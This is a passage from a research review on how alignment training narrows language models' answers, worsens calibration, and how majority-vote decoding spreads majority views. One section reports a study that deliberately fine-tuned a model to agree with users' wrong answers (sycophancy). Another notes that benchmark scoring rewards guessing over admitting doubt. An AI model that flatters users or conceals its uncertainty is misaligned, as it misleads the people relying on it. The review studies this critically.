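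The scores also cannot show which positions disappeared. If Instruct gave every user the same balanced overview of a dispute, its replies would be similar and would seldom contradict each other. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue that alignment does combine information from several of the base model's answers into one. In comparisons of replies to the PRISM prompts, GPT-4.1 mini preferred each aligned model's replies to the base model's more than 80 percent of the time. Users would probably agree that the replies had improved, but comparing two replies cannot show whether other users received the same reply.

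### Suppressing the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think model's answers vary less because it reasons first, which could lead it to the same conclusion every time. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer at once. On PRISM, variety rose only from 22 to 25 percent of the base model's level. On the school mathematics problems, variety did not change, although accuracy fell by 18 percent. The loss of variety on these tasks must therefore come from what the model learned and not from the act of reasoning.

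Suppressing the reasoning restored variety in summaries, so the researchers' claim that it never does so on any task is too strong. Without reasoning, the final Think model's summaries of Reddit posts were twice as far apart as with it, and regained 91 percent of the base model's variety. Summaries of news articles from two other collections also became more varied. Some of this variety was probably worthless, since the quality of summaries fell badly on at least one of the news collections. The model had also never been trained with its reasoning removed in this way.

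### How much of the loss is wrong answers

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones. This let them tell whether training had reduced variety only by removing mistakes, which is useful, or had also narrowed the range of correct answers.

The share of lost variety explained by the removal of wrong answers depends heavily on the task. It is more than 90 percent on one set of programming problems, 62 percent on another, and 36 to 43 percent on mathematics. On instructions with checkable requirements, such as a length limit, it is only about 17 percent, so most of the variety lost there consisted of acceptable replies.

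Nobody can repeat this calculation for disputes about values, because they have no answer key. The most similar checkable task is the one whose instructions leave most of the content open, and most of the variety lost on that task was real narrowing. The loss on PRISM is therefore unlikely to come mainly from removing errors, though some of it must, since base models often ramble or ignore the question.

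Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, show why accuracy should be measured alongside variety. The final Think model lost 79 percent of the base model's variety on these questions, about as much as on PRISM. All the models were less accurate when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers than when they took a single answer, which suggests that on some questions the models had converged on the misconception.

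### The branching factor

Researchers can also look for the narrowing inside a reply, one token at a time. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured what they call the branching factor, the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at each step. For a reply of N tokens whose total entropy is H, it is

B = exp(H/N).

The researchers tested Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on knowledge questions, news writing, stories and other tasks. Alignment reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. The drop could be much larger at the start of a reply, for example from 12 to 1.2. Alignment affected the branching factor more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of information in the prompt. This helps to explain why raising the temperature varies an aligned model's answers so little, since the model has few likely alternatives to choose from.

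But these figures describe wording. Even at 1.2 choices per step, a 100-token reply has 1.2^100, or roughly 80 million, effective versions, all of which might recommend a higher minimum wage. A large drop at the start may only mean that the assistant has learned a standard opening. Yang and colleagues did not analyse contested questions separately, so the branching factor does not directly estimate how many opinions a model expresses.

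They suspect that alignment mainly teaches a model to begin with phrases such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the base model could already write. To test this, they let a Llama 3 base model write most of a reply, but had a small aligned model supply a word whenever the base model was undecided. The aligned model supplied most of its words early in the reply, and the branching factor fell afterwards. This supports the idea that a few words can narrow what follows. But the aligned model chose words exactly where the base model had several options, so settling those choices in any other way might have had a similar effect.

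### Losses that depend on the recipe

Yang and colleagues also compared training stages, using prompts that asked for stories. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42 percent and DPO by 21 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning reduced it by 15 percent and DPO by 26 percent.

The researchers also compared several kinds of preference training, using a separate set of published models that all began from the same fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning had already lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO and classic RLHF each lowered it further, to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new preferences on the model's latest replies avoided part of this second drop. The researchers suggest that collecting new preferences exposes the model to replies that a fixed dataset leaves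 out, but they call the comparison a case study, not a ranking of methods.

These figures and the Olmo 3 results are evidence against the claim that the same stage always causes the loss. Preference training can increase the majority answer's share, as its mathematics predicts, but in most of these models imitation had already narrowed the range of answers. Fixing only the preference stage would have left most of the loss in place.

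### Where people agree and where they disagree

A more direct way to study contested questions is to compare models with people. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys from many countries, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles and quiz questions. They scored each model by how much closer it came to the human shares than an even split among the options:

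S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, even split)).

A perfect match scores 100 and an even split scores 0. For individual questions, the researchers divide by the average distance across the dataset, because the formula doesn't work when people's answers are evenly split. The best of 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8.

The researchers then compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where people mostly agree, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared when the entropy of the human answers reached about 80 percent of its maximum, which for two options is a split of about 75 to 25. Above that level, the tuned models did worse than the base models. The survey on income inequality, at 84 percent, is just above it.

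Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that alignment discards the range of human opinion, but two features of the study weaken that reading. First, they used letter probabilities for the base models but asked the tuned models to state what percentage of a group would choose each option, so the method differs as well as the training. Second, asking for percentages tests how well a tuned model can describe disagreement, not how varied its own answers are. When the researchers used letter probabilities for tuned models too, the scores were much worse and often far below zero.

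The scoring also favours a base model that hardly responds to the question. If the average distance in the dataset is 0.335, a model that always splits its probability evenly among four options scores about 10 on the income-inequality survey. It scores about −115 on a question where 97 percent of people choose one option and 1 percent choose each of the others. A model that recognizes the popular answer will score much higher on the second question but has little to gain on the first. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the probabilities base models give to answer letters can be close to even whatever the question. Part of the trend in SimBench could therefore arise without any loss of knowledge about disagreement.

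This cannot explain why tuned models do worse than base models on the most divisive questions, where the tuned models' stated percentages are too lopsided. Using a statistical model, Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning adds 6.5 points by improving understanding of the task and subtracts 1.7 points by lowering the entropy of the predictions. The net gain of 4.7 points is an average over all the questions, so tuned models could still do worse on the contested ones.

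SimBench also has scores for OLMo 2 after each stage:

| OLMo 2 size | Base | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

The first step is hard to interpret because the method changes there, but the later columns all use stated percentages. DPO made the smallest model worse at describing people's answers and the two larger ones better. The 13-billion-parameter model gained 30 points, although Yang and colleagues found that it lost the most variety in its stories at this same stage. A model can therefore get better at describing what people think while its writing becomes more predictable.

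### Base models that already converge

The studies so far treat the base model as the varied starting point. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that some of this variety is only apparent, because the base model already has strong preferences that ordinary prompts do not reveal.

They tested this with metaphors on five topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When they asked the Llama 3.1 base model to complete a plain sentence about time, it compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same request, it called time a river in 87 of 100 samples. A few words in the style of an assistant narrowed the answers without any alignment training, much as in the branching-factor experiment.

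A second experiment examined what fine-tuning adds. The researchers trained the same base model on about a thousand general examples, including 30 metaphors on other topics. For four of the five topics, the model came to use one image most often, although no example had supplied it. The researchers then added a single metaphor for each topic. When this metaphor used the model's most common image, that image's share rose to between 48 and 92 percent. When it used an image that ranked sixth, the share reached only 1 to 12 percent. The model did not adopt comparisons with food, such as time as a sandwich.

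Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. Their own results limit this claim, because the model did learn the food metaphor for time when it appeared five to seven times in the training set. Commercial training sets contain far more examples, and a developer's view of a contested topic could easily appear in more than seven of them. The most common image also sometimes differed between the base model, the researchers' fine-tuned model and Meta's assistant. This suggests that a base model can produce several common images, and that later training helps determine which one it uses most.

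The same pattern would matter a great deal for contested questions. If a base model leans towards one policy as soon as it takes on the role of an assistant, even perfectly balanced raters would not remove that lean, because the optimal model inherits it from its reference model. But metaphors are a poor guide to whether this happens, because writers repeat a cliché like "Time is a river" without disagreeing about anything, whereas arguments for and against a higher minimum wage both appear often in text. In the PRISM results, a base model's replies to value-laden prompts also vary widely, though those prompts did not include an assistant's opening.

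Fortier and colleagues also followed four models from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families through alignment, using 100 open-ended requests. Replies were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO and reinforcement learning made them only slightly more so. The requests that produced the most uniform replies at one stage nearly always did so at the next. These results agree with the finding that most of the narrowing happens during imitation. However, the comparison leaves out the base models, so it cannot show how much variety fine-tuning removed.

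### Models that vary more than people

Some models err in the other direction. Skobelev and colleagues explain why with a short calculation. Let h(a) be the share of people who give answer a, p(a) the model's share, and b(a) = p(a) − h(a) the model's error. The chance that two of the model's answers match exceeds the chance for two people by

Σ p(a)² − Σ h(a)² = Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ h(a) b(a).

The first sum on the right is never negative, so any error in the model's probabilities increases repetition through this sum. The second sum is negative when the model gives too little weight to popular answers, and it can outweigh the first. On the income-inequality survey, the model that always splits its probability evenly has sums of 0.125 and −0.25, so two of its answers match less often than two people's do, and it counts as too varied. The concentrated model has sums of 0.26 and 0.34, which both increase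 repetition.

Skobelev and colleagues trained small models on artificial languages with known probabilities and found errors in both directions, as they did with assistants' computer programs.

On opinion questions, they found too little variety in most of the assistants they tested. They gave four small models from Google and Alibaba questions from three large surveys, including the World Values Survey. For three of the four, two of a model's answers to the same question typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. The evidence that models can be too varied therefore comes mainly from code and artificial languages, not contested questions. Too much variety would be no better for users than too little if it meant giving a rare view as often as a common one.

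### The same answers from different companies

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used open-ended requests that allow many good replies to test whether different companies' models narrow to the same answers. Models of many families and sizes repeated themselves and gave answers similar to other models'. Most such requests are creative or practical, so the finding concerns ideas and phrasing more than positions in a dispute.

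Fortier and colleagues used 100 of these requests in their comparison of training stages. In their metaphor experiment, they gave the assistant-style opening to three base models, Llama 3.1 (Meta), Olmo 3 (the Allen Institute) and Qwen3 (Alibaba). All three most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge. For hope they gave a light, a candle and a lighthouse, which are nearly the same idea. None of the three had gone through alignment, so the agreement most likely comes from the text they were trained on.

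Llama's metaphor for time, however, was a river in 87 percent of cases, while Olmo's was a thief in 85 percent and Qwen's in 76 percent. An answer from Olmo would therefore match one from Qwen at least 65 percent of the time, but would match one from Llama at most 24 percent.

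## Overconfidence after alignment training

When a model narrows to one answer, its confidence in that answer rises by any measure based on its probabilities. This is an improvement if accuracy rises as much as confidence, but if accuracy stays the same, the model has become overconfident.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plotted the model's calibration before and after post-training. Calibration was good before and noticeably worse afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say developers have since stopped publishing such results. They found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they call this an illustration and not a full survey. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who need both the base model and the aligned one, so in practice they study fairly small open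 models.

### The same models before and after

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) made the broadest comparison of this kind in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, as a first step towards repairing the damage by merging the two models' weights. The table shows their results on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from 14 fields, with up to ten options per question.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, aligned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, aligned |
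|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.07 | 0.66 | 11.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.64 | 27.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.02 | 0.53 | 42.4% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 | 0.48 | 49.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.06 | 0.33 | 28.7% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.04 | 0.47 | 32.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.19 | 32.7% | 37.7% |

When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. The aligned Gemma 3 12B was right 40 percent of the time with an ECE of 0.53, so its average confidence must have been about 93 percent. Hu and colleagues report average confidence directly for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It rose from around 40 percent to over 90 percent in the Gemma 3 models after alignment, while the 12B model's accuracy fell from 34.7 to 33.6 percent.

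A model can become more overconfident even as its accuracy improves. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the 12B model's accuracy rose from 54 to 63 percent after alignment, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.02 to 0.33.

Hu and colleagues write that expected calibration error consistently increases by an order of magnitude, and that the loss of calibration appears to be an inherent side effect of current methods. But in their figures, the increase is more than twentyfold for two of the Gemma models and only about threefold for Llama 3.1, which also gained five points of accuracy. A loss that varies this much must depend on how the developer trained the model, so other training methods might avoid more of it.

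The evaluation also compares the probabilities of the listed options without letting the model reason first. Aligned models normally write out some reasoning before answering a hard question. The table therefore shows their confidence in an immediate choice, which may differ from their confidence after reasoning.

### Base models and other exceptions

Base models are not always well calibrated. On GPQA, the Qwen2.5 3B base model had an ECE of 0.18 and the 7B version 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the Gemma 3 12B base model. A model can also have a low ECE without knowing the answers, since one that gives each of ten options 10 percent is almost perfectly calibrated. Before alignment, Gemma 3 1B was right on 11 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions, about what guessing among ten options would achieve.

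Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning step by step can also make a base model poorly calibrated. They compared stages of training using Zephyr, a chat model built from the base model Mistral 7B by supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The finished model was significantly miscalibrated, and the version with only supervised fine-tuning was less so. This fits their theory, because supervised fine-tuning, unlike DPO, still minimizes log loss on text.

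Fine-tuning does not always make calibration worse. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested image question-answering models before and after fine-tuning and found that calibration declined on some datasets but more often improved. Aligned models also differ greatly in calibration. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right 55 percent of the time. This shows that a model sold as an assistant can be close to calibrated on a demanding exam, but a comparison of two different models does not show how alignment affected either one.

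Some of the overconfidence may come from the chat format. An aligned model is trained to reply to a user as an assistant, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested aligned models only in that format, so they could not show whether a model was miscalibrated in general or only in the assistant role. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that aligned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. The question and the answer are identical in both cases, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain the gap.

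### When every sample agrees

A developer who wants an assistant to warn users about doubtful answers can ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns this idea into a number. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, for example ten at a temperature of 1.
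2. Compare the answers in pairs, usually with a small model that judges entailment. Two answers mean the same if each follows from the other.
3. Put answers with the same meaning into one group, and calculate each group's share of the samples.
4. Calculate the entropy of those shares.

If six of ten answers give 1871 as someone's year of birth, three give 1872 and one gives 1878, the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. If all ten give 1871, it is zero. The developer then treats answers with high entropy as likely to be wrong.

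Researchers test an entropy score by calculating its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a useless one has 0.5.

Narrowing a model's outputs removes the variation that semantic entropy uses to detect uncertainty. Suppose that, on each question in a set, a model gives its most common answer 60 percent of the time and one other answer 40 percent of the time, and that the most common answer is right on 60 percent of the questions. Ten samples will all agree on fewer than 1 percent of the questions. If alignment raises the most common answer's share to 98 percent without teaching the model anything new, ten samples will all agree on about 82 percent of the questions. The semantic entropy of those answers will be zero, although 40 percent of the most common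 answers are still wrong. Drawing more samples would hardly help, because nearly all of them would repeat the same answer.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tries to measure how often an aligned model's answers to the same question all fall into one group. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the models it tests have at most 14 billion parameters. Liu sampled ten short answers to each of the 790 TruthfulQA questions from the aligned version of Qwen3 14B. All ten fell into one group on 40 percent of the questions. Semantic entropy is zero on those questions whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC for detecting wrong answers among them is exactly 0.5.

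Token entropy still provided some signal on the same questions. Liu averaged the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over a single reply and obtained an AUROC of 0.60. In the Zephyr line, the finished model kept 66 percent of its base model's token entropy. It still gave some probability to alternative words, even when the choice among them no longer changed the answer.

But narrowing explains only part of the failure, because semantic entropy reached an AUROC of just 0.57 even on the questions where the answers fell into several groups. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions TruthfulQA tests for can give wrong answers that vary little. On school mathematics problems, token entropy detected errors better, with an AUROC of up to 0.72, but reply length reached 0.85.

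### How firm the 40 percent is

The share of questions with a single group depends heavily on how Liu decides whether two answers are the same. The main method counts the pairs of adjacent letters the answers share, which measures wording more than meaning. On all 790 questions, this method gives 40 percent and grouping by embeddings gives 79 percent. On the first 200 questions, letter pairs give 28.5 percent and mutual entailment, the test in step 2 above, gives 6 to 9 percent. For the aligned version of Mistral 7B, the share varies even more, from 1 percent by letter pairs on 200 questions to 78 percent by embeddings on the first 50.

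Liu argues that entailment separates answers that agree on the main point but add different details. This is plausible, but the embedding-based groupings are also doubtful. When Liu repeated the test with a second embedding model, both models put the answers to most questions into a single group, but their group counts for individual questions had a correlation of only 0.03. Liu treats the similar totals as independent confirmation, but if both models were detecting when answers mean the same thing, they should largely agree on which questions have such answers.

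One set of figures is also inconsistent with the described method. A stricter similarity threshold can split groups but not merge them, so fewer questions should end up with a single group. Liu instead reports that the share of single-group questions rises from 28 to 55 percent as the letter-pair threshold increases from 0.3 to 0.5.

The share also depends on the limit on answer length. On 50 questions, the share for Qwen3 14B fell from 32 percent with a 40-token limit to 8 percent with a 200-token limit. Longer texts have fewer letter pairs in common even when they agree, so some of that fall comes from the measure itself.

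Comparisons between models are more reliable because they use the same method. When answers to the same 200 questions were grouped by letter pairs, all answers fell into a single group on 1 percent of questions for the Qwen3 14B base model and 28.5 percent for the aligned version. Among other aligned models, the share was 5.5 percent for Llama 3.2 3B, 4 percent for Zephyr and 0.5 percent for Tülu 3. Liu's advice to measure this share for each model before relying on repeated samples seems sound whatever the exact numbers are.

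Liu also concludes, on thin evidence, that DPO causes the collapse and supervised fine-tuning does not. In the Zephyr line, all ten answers agreed on none of the 200 questions before fine-tuning, on three (1.5 percent) after it, and on eight (4 percent) after DPO. The average number of answer groups fell about as much after fine-tuning, from 9.3 to 8.6, as it did after DPO, from 8.6 to 8.0. Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless found the finished Zephyr model significantly miscalibrated, so overconfidence can be serious even when a model's ten answers rarely all agree.

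Varying the wording of a question may reveal uncertainty that repeated sampling misses. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat version's answers depended more on how the question was phrased. Rephrasing did little to improve the base model's calibration, which was already good with a single phrasing. A chat model may thus give the same answer ten times to one phrasing and a different answer to another.

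### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can produce overconfidence even without human judges who favor confident replies, because the usual reward depends only on whether the answer is right. A model with grounds for only 60 percent confidence in an answer earns the most reward by giving that answer every time.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked the effect in Qwen3 8B during GRPO training. They tested the model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. To isolate overconfidence, they calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) only over bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

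The paper describes the result as severe, but most of the overconfidence existed before this training began. The starting model, Qwen3 8B, had already gone through post-training, so it was not a base model in the sense used here. The paper also finds an ECE above 0.3 in every "base" model it tested on competition mathematics, which does not contradict the evidence that models trained only on text can be well calibrated on simpler questions. It is also unclear what the confidence figures measure. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the probability of the whole reply, which would be close to zero for a long solution, so averages near 0.9 presumably refer to the final answer or to a per-token average.

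Their theoretical argument is that training for accuracy works against calibration. Let R be 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, let φ be the confidence attached to a reply, and let c be the model's average confidence. If ℓ is the penalty for miscalibration, the overlap between the direction that improves accuracy and the direction that improves calibration is

−(∂ℓ/∂c) · Cov(R, φ).

In an overconfident model, the penalty grows with confidence, so the first factor, ∂ℓ/∂c, is positive. Ma and colleagues assume that correct replies tend to have higher confidence, which makes the covariance positive too, so the overlap is negative. Training shifts probability towards the replies most likely to be right. Because those replies also have the highest confidence, average confidence rises when it should fall.

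The calculation of how to improve calibration assumes that accuracy stays fixed. In real training accuracy rises too, and if it rises faster than confidence, the gap between them shrinks. The theory therefore identifies a pressure towards overconfidence but does not prove that every accuracy gain makes calibration worse. Another proposition in the paper is that any model with the highest possible accuracy must put all its probability on one reply. This is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct replies is equally accurate.

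### Training a model to flatter

Preference training can also reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. A model trained this way might learn to sound certain about whatever pleases people. Sahoo (2026) tested this idea on Qwen3 8B in a workshop paper, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, using training prompts that contained a planted wrong answer. The reward was 1 for agreeing with that answer, −1 for contradicting it, and 0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for language that expressed certainty.

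Calibration was about the same before and after the training. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 before and 0.103 after, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). A control model fine-tuned on correct answers to trivia questions had an ECE of 0.099.

This null result is weak evidence that sycophancy is harmless. Sahoo notes that the model resisted the planted answers from the start, and suggests that longer training would have had a larger effect. The test questions were also ordinary exam items that included no user opinion. Sycophancy might distort a model's confidence only when a user has expressed a view, as people often do when they ask about politics. The paper describes its starting model as raw pretrained weights in one place and as instruction-tuned in another, so its results cannot be used to compare a base model with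 an aligned one.

### Confidence stated in words

Most users never see a model's probabilities, only the confidence it states in words, and the two can differ. A narrower range of answers does not necessarily raise the model's stated confidence, although training can change that confidence directly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research in which aligned models' stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than their probabilities.

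When Liu asked Qwen3 14B whether its own TruthfulQA answers were true, it labelled 90 percent of them true, although only 42 percent were correct. Its judgements had an AUROC of 0.43, so wrong answers were slightly more likely than right ones to be labelled true. On school mathematics, the AUROC was 0.61. The two sets of results for stated confidence come from different models, questions and prompts, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that stated confidence is sensitive to how it is elicited.

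Benchmark scoring may also discourage models from expressing doubt. Most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting doubt. Developers who choose training methods by these scores will favour models that guess.

### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all the tests in this section use questions with a known correct answer, which limits what they imply for contested ones. A dispute about values has no answer key, so the results cannot show that a model is overconfident about euthanasia. They do show that post-training can raise a model's average confidence from 40 to over 90 percent without making its answers more accurate. If post-training has the same effect on the income-inequality question, a model with a mild preference for a higher minimum wage would choose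 it almost every time. The near-certain poll answers that Santurkar and colleagues recorded in 2023 are consistent with this, but none of the calibration studies tested it.

A model can be overconfident in the strict sense about open empirical disputes and forecasts, because these questions have correct answers. But exam results are an uncertain guide to a model's calibration on them. Examiners choose questions whose answers experts agree on, and those answers often appear in the text that models learn from. Experts don't agree on whether there will be a recession next year, and the training text can't contain the outcome. A model could be well calibrated on medical exams and poorly calibrated on forecasts, or the reverse.

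Semantic entropy is hard to interpret on any contested question, whether or not the model's answers vary. Suppose a model supports euthanasia in five samples and opposes it in five others. The entropy is 0.69 nats, and a developer who uses the score to detect errors would flag the answers as doubtful, although informed people hold both views. If the model instead gives ten similar overviews of the debate, the entropy is close to zero, and the developer would interpret this as certainty, although every answer describes a disagreement.

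Liu suggests that contested claims tend to produce several groups of answers because the training text conflicts. In Liu's example, the model was asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride in 1775. It sometimes gave the popular misquotation, "The British are coming!", and sometimes the historians' version. The answer is settled, though part of the public gets it wrong, so the variation is a sign of error rather than of a range of informed views.

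## Decoding methods that look for consensus

Training determines a model's probabilities, and decoding turns them into a reply. Some decoding methods look for the answer that most of a model's samples, or several copies of the model, agree on. These methods can give nearly every user the majority's answer even if the model's probabilities exactly match the share of survey respondents who gave each answer.

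### Greedy decoding and low temperatures

If the answer is a single letter and the model favours A over B by 60 to 40, greedy decoding gives every user A, because it always takes the most likely token. Sampling at a low temperature has nearly the same effect. A temperature of 0.5 raises A's share to 69 percent, and 0.1 raises it to 98 percent.

In free text, greedy decoding can miss the position that a model takes most often. Suppose 60 percent of a model's sampled replies support a higher minimum wage, but they open with three different words, each with a probability of 20 percent. The other 40 percent oppose it and all open with the same word. Greedy decoding starts with that word, so every user receives a reply opposing the increase.

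### Voting over samples

Self-consistency avoids this problem by counting final answers instead of following the likeliest words. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, describe three steps:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample many replies, for example 40 at a temperature of 0.7.
3. Extract the final answer from each reply and return the most common one.

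Self-consistency counts only the final answers in its vote, so two replies that reach the same number by different reasoning count as two votes for it. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5 percent under greedy decoding to 74.4 percent.

The table shows how often a majority vote returns the model's more likely answer, assuming the samples are independent and there are only two answers.

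| Model's split | 1 sample | 5 samples | 25 samples | 101 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 52% | 54% | 58% |
| 55/45 | 55% | 59% | 69% | 84% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When a model's answers split 60/40, a majority vote over 101 samples has about the same effect as preference training with β = 0.1 on raters who split 60/40. The effects also add up. If preference training has turned a 55/45 split among raters into an 88/12 split in the model, a vote over 25 samples returns the majority's side more than 99.999 percent of the time.

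With more than two answers, the result of a vote depends on how far the top answer leads the runner-up. In the income-inequality survey, the minimum wage has 55 percent support and the next most popular answer has 20 percent. A vote over 25 samples from the proportional model therefore returns the minimum wage about 98 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent if a single alternative had the other 45 percent.

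The method returns only the winning answer, but a developer could also show users the vote count. A count of 15 to 10, for example, shows that the model was divided. Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the winner was highly correlated with accuracy, and they suggest treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. Semantic entropy uses the same kind of samples to detect low confidence.

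A model can look consistent while still giving weight to other answers. Bartsch, Jorgensen and Rosati (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, asked OpenAI models to continue number sequences that had two or more correct continuations. The models' average consistency ranged from 67 to 82 percent, but they usually gave significant probability to the alternatives. Someone who saw only the winning continuation could not tell whether the sequence had other correct ones.

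### What the vote assumes

Voting improves accuracy if correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem correctly 40 percent of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10 percent of the time. A single sample is usually wrong, but a vote over 40 samples is right about 99 percent of the time. If all the wrong samples have the same answer instead, the vote is right only about 10 percent of the time.

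The method therefore needs varied samples. Wang and colleagues found that voting helped less than it did with ordinary sampling when they generated the replies with beam search, which keeps the most likely partial texts and produces less variety.

The assumption that sound reasoning leads to a single answer fails for disputes about values. Two careful arguments about euthanasia can start from different values and reach opposite conclusions, so the samples in the minority may contain no mistakes. An open empirical dispute does have a correct answer, but 40 samples from one model are not independent judgements of the evidence, because they share the same training. The vote mainly reflects which answer that training made more likely.

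This conclusion is an inference, because the main experiments on self-consistency and the related methods below use questions with an answer key or texts with a reference version, not opinion questions.

### When samples agree on a wrong answer

Agreement among a model's answers can mislead even when a question has a known correct answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined batches of 50 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in which the most common answer was wrong. They asked how much of the agreement would arise if the model had fixed preferences on each question and drew every answer independently. To find out, they estimated those preferences from other batches of answers to the same question and then simulated new batches.

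The simulation reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the observed agreement on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and 59 to 78 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. For five open models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both. Zhang and colleagues caution that they collected the open models' answers under a different procedure, which may explain the gap between those models and GPT-4.1.

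Samples thus agree on a wrong answer largely because the model has a stable preference for it. Drawing more samples measures that preference more precisely but does not test whether the answer is right. The study does not identify where these preferences come from, though a common misconception in the training text could produce one. Strong agreement on a contested question would be equally weak evidence that one side is correct.

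### Using the minority's answers

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mirror-Consistency*, object that voting ignores minority answers, which often point to possible mistakes. Their method samples one reply at a time and compares its answer with the majority answer so far. If the two differ, the model writes down what might explain the difference and adds a suggestion to a checklist, which it uses when generating the next reply. After the last round, the method still returns the most common answer, with the share of replies that gave it as the confidence.

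This made the confidence more accurate. With GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, the expected calibration error fell from 0.081 under self-consistency to 0.039. On a second set of arithmetic problems, the error hardly changed, from 0.044 to 0.042. With Qwen-turbo, a model from Alibaba, it fell from 0.154 to 0.102 on the first set and from 0.196 to 0.103 on the second.

Huang and colleagues tested calibration only on arithmetic, where a dissenting answer is usually a mistake that rechecking can find. If two replies about euthanasia differ because they give different weight to autonomy and the protection of life, there may be nothing to correct. The arithmetic results don't show whether the checklist would make later replies address both values or push them all towards one side.

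### Consensus in free text

Ordinary voting needs short answers that a program can match exactly. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) instead put all the sampled replies, usually eight, into one prompt and ask the model to select the most consistent one. On TruthfulQA, this raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1 percent under greedy decoding to 67.7 percent for Google's PaLM 2-L, and from 79.8 to 82.5 percent for GPT-3.5.

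Consensus may not explain all of that gain. When Chen and colleagues asked the model to pick the most detailed summary of a long document instead of the most consistent one, the summaries scored even higher. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, measured how often the selected reply came from the largest group of equivalent replies. With Llama 3.1 8B, universal self-consistency picked such a reply 79 percent of the time, averaged over seven sets of questions, compared with 75 percent for a random pick. The model was evidently choosing partly for reasons other than consistency.

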